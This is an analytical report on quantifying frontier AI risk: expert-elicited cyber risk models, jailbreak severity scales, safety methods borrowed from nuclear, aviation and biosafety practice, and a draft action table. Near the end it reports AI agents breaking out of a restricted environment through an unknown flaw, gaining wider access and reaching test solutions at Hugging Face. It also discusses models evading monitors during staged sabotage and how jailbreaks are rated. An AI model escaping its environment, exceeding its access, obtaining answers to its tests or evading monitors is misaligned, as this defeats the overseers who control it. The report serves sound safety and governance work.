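| Factor | 5% chance it is lower | Most likely | 5% chance it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 10% | 61% | 92% |
| Chance of gaining wider access rights | 18% | 76% | 95% |
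| Victim's recovery cost | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

AI raises the most likely number of groups from 10 to 12, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about the starting number. The model may still be informative about the direction of the change, because an error in the starting number affects both figures, but it is much less informative about which row of a matrix the hazard belongs in.

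The modeled risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. No single factor of the four accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Because the factors are multiplied together, raising all four by half makes the total about five times as large.

In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated specialists' rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the specialists' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. This lowers the average when the baseline has a long upper tail, so part of the apparent fall came from the method.

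On the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts largely agreed about the chance of completing each step, with an average difference under 6%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be too low.

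The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the factor's baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts should have been less certain when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some were, but for others, certainty had almost no relationship to distance from the average. The researchers point out that agreement would not have proved the experts right, because all nine could have been wrong.

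Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so they leave out the effect of safeguards, and they also leave out improvements by defenders. The models scale up the rates of attacks that already happen, so if nobody currently carries out an attack, its estimated rate stays at zero however much AI helps attackers. This excludes many of the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are about.

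A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, suspected that describing a model to experts and asking them directly for the yearly risk would give better results than the detailed method. Nobody can test this for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to score the two methods against, but someone could test it on ordinary cybercrime. One clear advantage of the detailed method is that if two experts disagree by a factor of ten about the total, they can see whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about the chance of getting into a network, and look for evidence on that.

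The estimates also become outdated quickly. The "best available" AI in these risk models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Less than a year after SaferAI ran its final simulations, OpenAI reported that Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser. The estimates for an AI that could solve every task were hypothetical at the time, but they are probably now more relevant than those for the "best available" AI.

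### When an estimate covers three rows

Suppose experts estimate that a catastrophe would occur with a frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year. If each row of a risk matrix covers a tenfold range of frequencies, that estimate spans three rows and does not determine a single cell. The drafter can still pick one, but the choice will depend on a convention about how to average the range.

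The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 3,200, which belongs in the middle row. But if every point on that scale is equally likely, the expected frequency is about 1 in 700, because the few high values contribute most of the total. That frequency belongs in the top row. Both calculations are correct, so someone could use the first figure to justify a release or the second to oppose it.

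The range also extends above and below 1 in 5,000 a year, the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. Under the same assumption, the true frequency has a 57% chance of being above that limit. A matrix entry that reflected this uncertainty would shade all three cells and state that percentage.

Wider rows would make the table look more definite, but the experts would know no more than before. The US military's "Remote" row, for example, runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 and would cover two-thirds of the range.

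### Should a risk estimate decide anything?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. They distinguish two ways a company can use a limit on risk. It can compare its risk estimate with the limit each time it decides whether to release a model, as firms in many other industries do. Or it can use the limit once, beforehand, to work out which model abilities should trigger safeguards, much as US nuclear regulators use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

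To use a limit in the second way, a company would:

1. state how much risk it will accept;
2. model the paths from a model's abilities to the harm;
3. find the ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit, and make that the capability threshold;
4. choose safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit.

After that, the company tests for the ability instead of making a new risk estimate for every decision. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than $50 million a year to ransomware losses. Based on SaferAI's figures, the model would reach that limit if it raised the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to about 9.5% and nothing else changed. The company would then look for the test task at which experts expect that rise.

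The three researchers want companies to do this because otherwise a capability threshold has no stated connection to how much harm people will tolerate. A common limit would also help a company spend its safety budget consistently, since it could see whether another $1 million would do more against cyberattacks or biological weapons. The limit could stay the same as safeguards improved, whereas a rule that names a particular filter might keep that filter in use after it was outdated.

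They would not rely on the estimate alone, either to make decisions directly or to set the capability threshold. AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a general-purpose model has so many good and bad uses that setting a limit on harm raises difficult questions about how to account for the benefits. Someone must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards and how to treat uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit need public discussion, which a company can't replace with a calculation.

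Later work mostly supports their caution. SaferAI showed that a team can build the required model, at least for familiar crimes. But if human experts expect ten times the increase that simulated experts do, they will set the capability threshold at a much easier task, and the limit doesn't determine which group a company should believe. The three researchers said that risk estimates should play a larger role if they became more reliable. That had not happened by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the traditional methods as a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation.

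Their advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds has held up less well. They reasoned correctly that abilities are easier to evaluate than risk, but in three of the four cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer acted because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Murray and colleagues also object that a company that never estimates risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. None of the companies in SaferAI's study had taken even the first of the four steps, since none stated an acceptable combination of likelihood and severity.

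### Rating jailbreaks by how easy they are to use

Two recent scales avoid the frequency problem by rating how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak. The first followed a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which export controls took out of use for 19 days in the early summer of 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a common scale on 30 June, when it announced the model's return.

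Anthropic published a fuller draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July. Cyber Jailbreak Severity explained that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous. A government deciding whether a model can stay on the market needs to know which kind it faces.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of a similar scale for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

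| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain over existing tools? | Capability gain: the top score is 4, for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain: 0 to 3, where 3 is about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
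| How much effort does an attack then take? | Ease of weaponization: higher if the user needs less skill with AI | Ease of deployment: 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| How hard is the jailbreak to find? | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |
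| Result | The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower | The sum gives a rating from low to critical, with capability gain limiting it in both directions |

The Forum groups the first two questions as severity and the last two as likelihood, so its scale resembles a risk matrix. But how often an attack happens depends on more than ease. In SaferAI's formula, an easy jailbreak would increase the number of attackers and perhaps the number of attempts each one makes. The scales do not measure how many people want to carry out the attack. A public jailbreak that helps with sabotaging a water plant could get the highest score for ease although very few people would ever attempt the sabotage. Neither likelihood question specifies a period of time, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly frequency.

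The advantage is that people can check the answers. A testing team can search for a jailbreak online, or give it to several novices and record how many get it to work. Two teams that disagree about a score can repeat the test, which they can't do with an estimate of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

### What do the added scores mean?

Adding scores makes sense only if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same amount on every axis. Adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the factors, just as adding logarithms is. Anthropic intends its levels to work roughly this way, with each one several times more serious than the one below. But it gives no evidence that a point for discoverability and a point for capability gain represent the same multiple, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

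Suppose that each point of capability gain makes a jailbreak ten times as dangerous and each point on the other axes makes it twice as dangerous. One jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes. Another scores 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, and 2 each for ease and discovery. Both add up to 6, but the first is 25 times as dangerous. The Forum's rule that capability gain limits the result may reduce such errors at the extremes. In the middle of its scale, 34 combinations with some capability gain add up to 6, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart. Developers should therefore publish all four scores along with the rating.

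Anthropic allows assessors only to raise a level, a sensible rule that makes it harder for a company to justify a lower one. Assessors might raise the level if the model produced something dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak could be combined with others. But someone who wants a lower level can still argue for lower scores on the axes before they are added up. A zero for capability gain is especially useful to a company because the scoring then stops at level 0. Having an outside assessor score that axis would make the rule much stronger.

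The scale also leaves out some harms. Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic blocks some of these in other ways. In SaferAI's models, the largest proportional increase in risk was for amateur phishing, including emails that trick a company into paying a criminal. A jailbreak that helped with this kind of phishing could do a lot of damage but would probably get no rating.

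### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools attackers have on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high capability score. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this drop, because it applies only within one assessment and a later assessment starts from a new baseline.

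A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Engineers gain little by blocking something that any criminal can already buy. Tom's Hardware gives the example of black-market services that flood a website with traffic. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that today's advanced cyber ability may become common defensive practice, so a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date.

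Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other models already offer is a poor way to track the total danger. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock the same abilities would immediately score 0, although attackers would have at least as much help as before. If every developer measured itself against the others, all of them could report harmless jailbreaks while attacks became more common. The Frontier Model Forum was aware of this difficulty before it wrote its scale, and in 2025 it called the choice of baseline an open question.

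OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Jailbreak assessors could record two capability scores, one against current tools and one against those of a fixed year. Engineers could use the first score to decide what to fix, and the second would show whether models in general were giving attackers more help. If only the first score fell, the cause would be improvement in the available tools rather than a change in the model.

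### Does a rating oblige anyone to act?

Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's draft with three systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which is possible because there are records of attacks on thousands of earlier flaws. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a team's answers to a series of questions to determine what it should do, such as keep watching the flaw or fix it immediately.

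The jailbreak scales serve roughly the same purpose as the first system. A counterpart to the second may become possible, because jailbreaks are far more common than catastrophes and developers could pool records of how soon each one appeared in real misuse. Those records would give a measured frequency for only one step on the path to a disaster.

Neither scale appears to serve the same purpose as the third. Anthropic presents its levels as a common language for developers and governments, but its explanation of them includes no deadlines and does not specify who must act. Kumari reports that the Forum's ratings should help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first, but that order of priority does not set a deadline for fixing any of them.

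Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that companies listen to researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe a finding is, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on it. A shared scale could shorten the argument about severity, but each company would still set its own timetable. Two developers could both use the scale correctly even if one fixed a Critical jailbreak within a day and the other left it open for three months.

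## How other industries set action levels without a frequency

Engineers and regulators often have to choose safeguards against events whose frequency they can't estimate. They base the choice on something they can determine instead, such as how much control a computer has, what a laboratory stores, or how close the last incident came to a disaster. The jailbreak scales also work this way, but they only produce a rating, while most of the methods below specify a required action.

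### How much control does the software have?

The US military's system safety standard has no frequency classes for software. The reason, as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, is that most software is specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. Programmes instead rate each software function by the worst accident it could contribute to and how much control it has. The two ratings give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

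| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need someone or something else to complete them, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
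| Influential | Gives operators information, but they can avoid an accident without acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index sets a level of rigour, which is the amount of safety work the programme must do on the software. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

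Suppose an army buys a driverless truck that could run over a soldier, which is a Catastrophic accident. If the software steers and nobody could stop the truck in time, the index is 1. Adding a separate sensor that can stop the truck makes the software semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. If a driver must confirm every manoeuvre and several independent devices can catch a mistake, the index is 2. If the software only suggests a route, the index is 3.

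The rule for unfinished work is the part most worth copying, because it counts missing evidence against the programme and so gives the programme manager a reason to get it. If a team skips any of the index 1 tasks, the programme must record the software as a High risk. The manager then has to pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk. Unfinished work counts as a Serious risk at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4.

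The method assumes that more careful work produces safer software, which is very plausible, but nobody can convert a level of rigour into a failure rate. The standard also describes each level in only a sentence, so programmes need a more detailed guide to plan the work, such as *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018).

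Programmes must assess hazards from AI in the same process, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence purchasers. The control categories don't fit AI perfectly. An AI agent gains control whenever a user connects it to a new tool, so its category can change after the review. The human operator also counts as a safeguard in these categories, which is a mistake if the operator is the attacker.

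### Aviation's levels A to E

Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, bases its requirements on severity alone. Engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the more severe the effect, the more objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: people die and the aircraft is usually lost | 71 |
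| B | Hazardous: a few people are badly hurt or killed, or the crew may be unable to cope | 69 |
| C | Major: the crew's workload rises significantly, and people may be injured | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Software that moves the control surfaces of an airliner is usually Level A, and software that only plays films to passengers is Level E. The software's degree of control affects its level only through the effect of a failure. The required work increases most from Level D to Level C. Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, but Level A requires more independent checking and stricter tests. For example, if a Level A program unlocks a door when the aircraft is on the ground and the cabin pressure is low, testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own.

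If engineers get the severity wrong, they will set the wrong level. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, as only Major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after, in each case, a single faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its specification required, so more careful coding wouldn't have helped.

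### An attack or flood that the site must withstand

A regulator can also describe one severe event and require every site to withstand it, however rare it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for attacks on nuclear power plants. Its "design basis threat" includes an undisclosed number of well-trained attackers who are willing to die, as well as automatic weapons, vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and help from an insider.

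At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each nuclear plant's guards. Suppose plants had to be able to stop six attackers. If six mock attackers reached equipment they could sabotage to damage the reactor, the plant would have to strengthen its defences, even if nobody had ever attempted such an attack. If it would take twenty attackers to get that far, the plant would have met its obligation.

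The method requires someone to decide which attackers a private company should be able to stop. NRC rules don't require plants to defend against an enemy state, and in 2007 the agency declined to add attacks by aircraft, which it considered the government's job to stop. This division is sensible as long as the government covers the rest.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office criticized how the NRC chose the threat. It found that the agency had changed some of its staff's proposals after the industry commented on them, which made it appear that the NRC had considered what plants could feasibly defend against rather than what terrorists could do. Both questions are legitimate, but a drafter should answer them separately to show readers how much protection the plants gave up to save money.

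For dams, the equivalent is the probable maximum flood, the largest flood reasonably possible at the site. US federal guidance recommends it for new dams whose failure would probably kill someone, whatever condition the dam is in. To estimate it, engineers take each of the worst storms on record in the region, increase its rainfall to match the wettest air that could occur there, and place it over the dam's catchment.

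For example, suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air that held 50 mm of water, and the air in that region can hold up to 65 mm. Engineers scale the rainfall up to 300 × 65/50 = 390 mm. Over a catchment of 100 square kilometres, that is 39 million cubic metres of water. If 80% of it runs into a reservoir with room for 11 million, the spillway must safely carry away about 20 million cubic metres.

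If a dam's failure would cause economic damage but probably no deaths, the guidance uses a flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year. For the least dangerous dams, it uses a flood with a 1 in 100 chance. A frequency is therefore acceptable for small losses, where a bad estimate does less harm.

The protection can fail completely if the real event is larger than the reference event. The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 reached about 14. The company had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it asked for further study instead of building new defences. A drafter should therefore specify who must revise the reference event when new evidence appears, and how soon the site must be protected against the revised event.

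The word "maximum" is also doubtful, because there is no firm evidence that rainfall has an upper limit. For this reason, the US National Academies recommended in 2024 that the extreme rainfall behind these floods be redefined as rainfall with an extremely low yearly probability. Experts want to bring frequency back once the data and models are good enough.

### Matching the containment to the material

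Biologists choose a laboratory's safeguards mainly by what the organism could do if it escaped. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels. At Level 1, researchers can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. Level 2, which covers salmonella, adds restricted access and safety cabinets for work that creates spray. Tuberculosis bacteria usually need the controlled airflow of Level 3, and Ebola virus needs the sealed cabinets or pressurised suits of Level 4.

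The required level depends on the work as well as the organism. A hospital can run a routine Covid-19 test at Level 2, but researchers who grow the virus need Level 3 because they create much more of it. If a newly found virus closely resembles one that needs Level 4, researchers must keep it at Level 4 until they have enough data to justify a change. The same rule is useful for any hazard that nobody understands yet.

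The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from a release could spread. A Category 1 facility could seriously harm people outside the site, a Category 2 facility could harm people across the site, and a Category 3 facility could harm only people close by. Facilities in all three categories need a safety analysis that the department has approved.

Most facilities get their category from the quantity of radioactive material inside. Under the department's 1990s standard, the Category 3 threshold was 8.4 grams for plutonium-239 and 1.6 grams for tritium. Suppose a building holds 5 grams of plutonium and 0.8 grams of tritium. Each is below its own threshold, but the department adds the fractions:

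5/8.4 + 0.8/1.6 = 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10

The total is above 1, so the building belongs in Category 3. Adding up the hazards avoids the error of approving many of them one at a time.

The thresholds depend on assumptions about how much material would escape and how much people would breathe in. When the department's nuclear weapons agency updated these assumptions, the plutonium limit for one Los Alamos laboratory building rose from 8.4 to 38.6 grams, although the plutonium was no less dangerous than before. Anyone who publishes such a threshold should publish the calculation with it, so that outsiders can tell whether a later change corrects the assumptions or loosens the safety standard.

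Containment also fails if people are wrong about what they are handling. The CDC had adequate safeguards for live anthrax, but in June 2014 its staff sent samples to laboratories with weaker ones because they believed they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of employees may have been exposed.

### A proposal for AI hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would apply this method to AI. It calls for a common scale of AI hazard levels, explicitly modelled on the Department of Energy's categories and the CDC's biosafety levels, with required safeguards at each level. The proposal is unsigned, so it's hard to judge how much political support it has.

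The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan to put it into practice.

Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would check whether the safeguards matched each model's level while the company was still building it. The proposal compares this with the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Separate rules for military AI would require independent testing, and companies could face civil penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

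Putting examiners inside companies would address a recurring problem in the companies' own frameworks, where the developer both supplies the evidence and judges it. The agencies would also gain a common scale. But the proposal doesn't say how to decide a model's level, which is the hardest part. The Department of Energy can weigh plutonium, and there is no comparable quantity for a model. The agencies would probably have to rely on tests of what the model can do, so they would face the same disputes about capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI have had.

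The proposal also overstates the precedent when it claims that America doesn't let companies decide how to handle deadly pathogens. The CDC's biosafety manual is guidance, not law. Separate federal rules cover the most dangerous pathogens, and grant conditions bind many other laboratories, but a private company that uses neither those pathogens nor federal money has much more freedom. To make AI levels binding, Congress would have to go further than the biosafety manual does.

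### How close did the last incident come?

A near miss provides evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor suffered no serious damage because it was at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning went out. In March 1979, nearly the same sequence of events melted about half the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island.

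The NRC began grading such precursor events that year. Its analysts take the failures that happened as given and estimate the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 was a significant precursor, with an estimated chance of about 6 in 1,000.

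Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The other generator works, but analysts still use its normal failure rate, say 1 in 50, because it could have failed. Suppose also that if both generators failed, staff would fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10. The chance of core damage was then 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500, which makes the event significant. If both generators had started, the chance would have been 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000.

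The grade alone doesn't require a plant to do anything, but the NRC uses similar estimates, along with other criteria, to decide whether an incident needs a larger inspection team. The NRC also reports significant precursors to Congress.

This method still needs probabilities, but only for the steps that remained before an accident, and even those can be hard to estimate. A 1982 study for the NRC used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur roughly once in 200 to 600 years of a reactor's operation. An earlier government study had put it at about once in 20,000 years, and the industry argued that the new frequency was far too high. For AI, there isn't even an agreed list of the steps between an incident such as the Hugging Face breach and a catastrophe.

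Grading also depends on people reporting near misses. If a company treats every report as an admission of fault, employees will report fewer near misses, and its record will look better even though the company knows less about its risks.

### A decision tree that ends in an action

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a decision tree to decide how urgently to deal with software flaws. Its version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), published in 2022, has four questions:

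- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does the flaw give them total or only partial control of the software?
- How badly would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle. "Track*" means fixing it on the same schedule but monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

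For example, software that a hospital can't run without might have a flaw that attackers could exploit automatically to gain total control. The decision is Attend if nobody has exploited the flaw yet, and Act once attackers do. If the same unexploited flaw is in a screen that displays the canteen menu, the decision is only Track.

The tree doesn't add up scores, so it avoids treating a point for one factor as equal to a point for another. Someone still had to choose an outcome for each of the 36 combinations of answers, but a critic can object to the outcome for one combination, and CISA can change it without affecting the others.

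CISA's 2021 directive covered flaws that attackers were already exploiting. By default, it gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix newly discovered ones, a firmer deadline than "as soon as possible". The directive made clear what triggered action, when it was due and who was responsible.

The tree works well for software flaws because attacks are common and defenders can often see them. A successful attack on one company is harmful, but it gives thousands of others warning. If the first successful attack could start a pandemic, requiring the strongest action only after that attack would be too late, so the tree's questions would have to cover earlier signs.

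### What must someone know in place of a frequency?

Each method replaces the frequency with a different piece of knowledge, and a drafter should choose the one whose evidence is actually available.

| Method | What someone must know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software control and rigour | What the software controls, who can step in, and the worst result | The software gains control after the review, or engineers underrate the harm |
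| Reference event | The worst attack or natural event that the site should withstand | A worse event happens |
| Containment class | What the material is, how much there is, and what it could do if it escaped | Someone misidentifies the material |
| Precursor grading | What failed, and how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail | Nobody reports the near miss, or analysts miss a path to disaster |
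| Decision tree | The answers to a few questions about present conditions | The evidence arrives after the harm |

Some of these systems still take likelihood into account. A regulator who requires plants to stop six attackers but not sixty has made a rough judgement about which attack is more plausible. CISA's question about exploitation also indicates likelihood, because a flaw that criminals already use is more likely to cause harm soon. Control categories and containment classes depend on likelihood least, but they require the most detailed knowledge of the hazard.

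### Does ignoring likelihood waste money?

Critics can fairly object that these methods direct effort toward remote dangers. Suppose a town has $20 million to spend on one of two projects. Enlarging a spillway would prevent a flood that would kill 50 people once in 100,000 years, saving an average of 0.0005 lives a year. Rebuilding a road junction where someone dies every two years would save 0.5 lives a year. The junction project would save a thousand times as many lives for the same money, but this difference would not show up under a rule that considers only the severity of a dam failure.

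Even if the flood came once in 1,000 years, the junction would save ten times as many lives as the spillway. The usual objection, that nobody really knows the flood's frequency because the estimate comes from about a century of records, therefore doesn't justify choosing the spillway. A rough upper estimate of the frequency is sometimes enough to decide, and a drafter who can make such an estimate should do so before choosing a method that ignores frequency.

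The reply is much stronger if 50,000 people live below the dam. The two projects would save the same number of lives if the frequency is once in 100,000 years, but the spillway would save a hundred times as many if it is once in 1,000 years. The decision depends almost entirely on this frequency, which nobody can estimate well, and guessing too low could leave a city destroyed. Acting on severity is reasonable in that case. Frontier AI developers are closer to it than to the small town, because their worst scenarios are very severe and their experts disagree widely about likelihood.

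Regulators can also limit waste without estimating a frequency. US dam guidance lets an owner design for a smaller flood if a dam failure during a larger one would do little extra harm, for instance because the valley would already be under water. The military standard requires less analysis of software that has less control. But none of the five methods sets a budget, so an organisation that uses one still has to compare the cost of each safeguard with other uses of the money.

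## Writing an action table for a frontier model

A developer can combine parts of several of these methods in one action table. The example below covers unauthorised cyber activity by a model with tool access, meaning it can run code, browse the web or operate other software. Figures without a named source are illustrative.

### Choosing the severity class

In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition that suits this risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and compromise the rules or security measures the operator has set.

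A criminal who uses a model to steal data and a model that breaks out of a test inside the company present different risks, so they need separate tables. Checking customers' identities may stop the criminal, but it does nothing to contain the model.

| Severity class | Worst result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model leaves its test environment but enters no outside system |
| 2 | The model enters an outside system, nobody dies and the damage is under $10 million |
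| 3 | 1 to 50 deaths, or $10 million to $1 billion of damage |
| 4 | More than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage |

The boundary of Class 4 uses the figures from OpenAI's governance framework. The Hugging Face breach probably belongs in Class 2, but a drafter should choose the class by the worst result the model could plausibly cause, which may be far worse than the last incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends looking at past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive self-spreading program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. A model that released something similar could accidentally do as much harm, so this risk belongs in Class 4.

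### What the model must be able to do

The Forum advises companies to write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete, and to look for the hardest steps. The Hugging Face breach is a real example. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the agents used an unknown flaw in an internal software server to reach the internet. They gained wider access rights and moved through OpenAI's research network, then found ways into Hugging Face's systems and reached test solutions stored in a database there.

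Each step requires an ability, and the drafter needs a measurable sign of each one.

| Ability | Measurable sign |
|---|---|
| Getting out of a test environment | Share of practice environments, each with one hidden flaw, that the model escapes |
| Breaking into well-defended systems | Number of previously unknown flaws that it exploits in a week of testing |
| Completing a long attack without help | Length of cyber task that it completes half the time |
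| Avoiding the monitors | Share of staged sabotage that monitors miss when testers tell the model to evade them |

The model must also try to do these things, and testers can measure how often it attempts an unauthorised attack when one would help it finish a task. A high rate is a good reason to tighten the safeguards, but tests can miss failures, so a low rate is a poor reason to relax them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a long-running model internally saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't caught.

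The example uses task length as its main trigger, because a long attack usually requires the other abilities too. Testers measure task length by the time a human expert takes, regardless of how long the model takes. The threshold is 40 hours, or one working week. That is much looser than the eight hours in METR's template, and a real developer would have to justify the choice.

One way to set a threshold is to ask experts which tasks correspond to a given increase in risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest doing this with a structured survey. For example, experts could be asked which cyber task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a large American company. They may disagree widely, but they would at least be giving reasons for a threshold of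 40 hours instead of 8.

### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Campos and colleagues pair two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the length of cyber task a model can complete. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that a safeguard works, such as the share of escape attempts that monitors stop. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a corresponding threshold. If it doesn't, the developer must pause development until it does.

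The right pair depends on how much risk the developer will tolerate. Setting two of the three values determines the third.

Suppose a company will tolerate 0.01 Class 4 incidents a year from this cause. It logs 100 serious escape attempts a year, and its experts think that 1 in 500 would end in a Class 4 incident if nothing stopped it. That is 0.2 incidents a year, so the safeguards have to stop 95% of the attempts. For a more capable model, the experts raise the chance to 1 in 100, or 1 incident a year, so the safeguards have to stop 99%. If the company's monitors can't do better than 95%, it can't run the second model with tools and stay within its limit.

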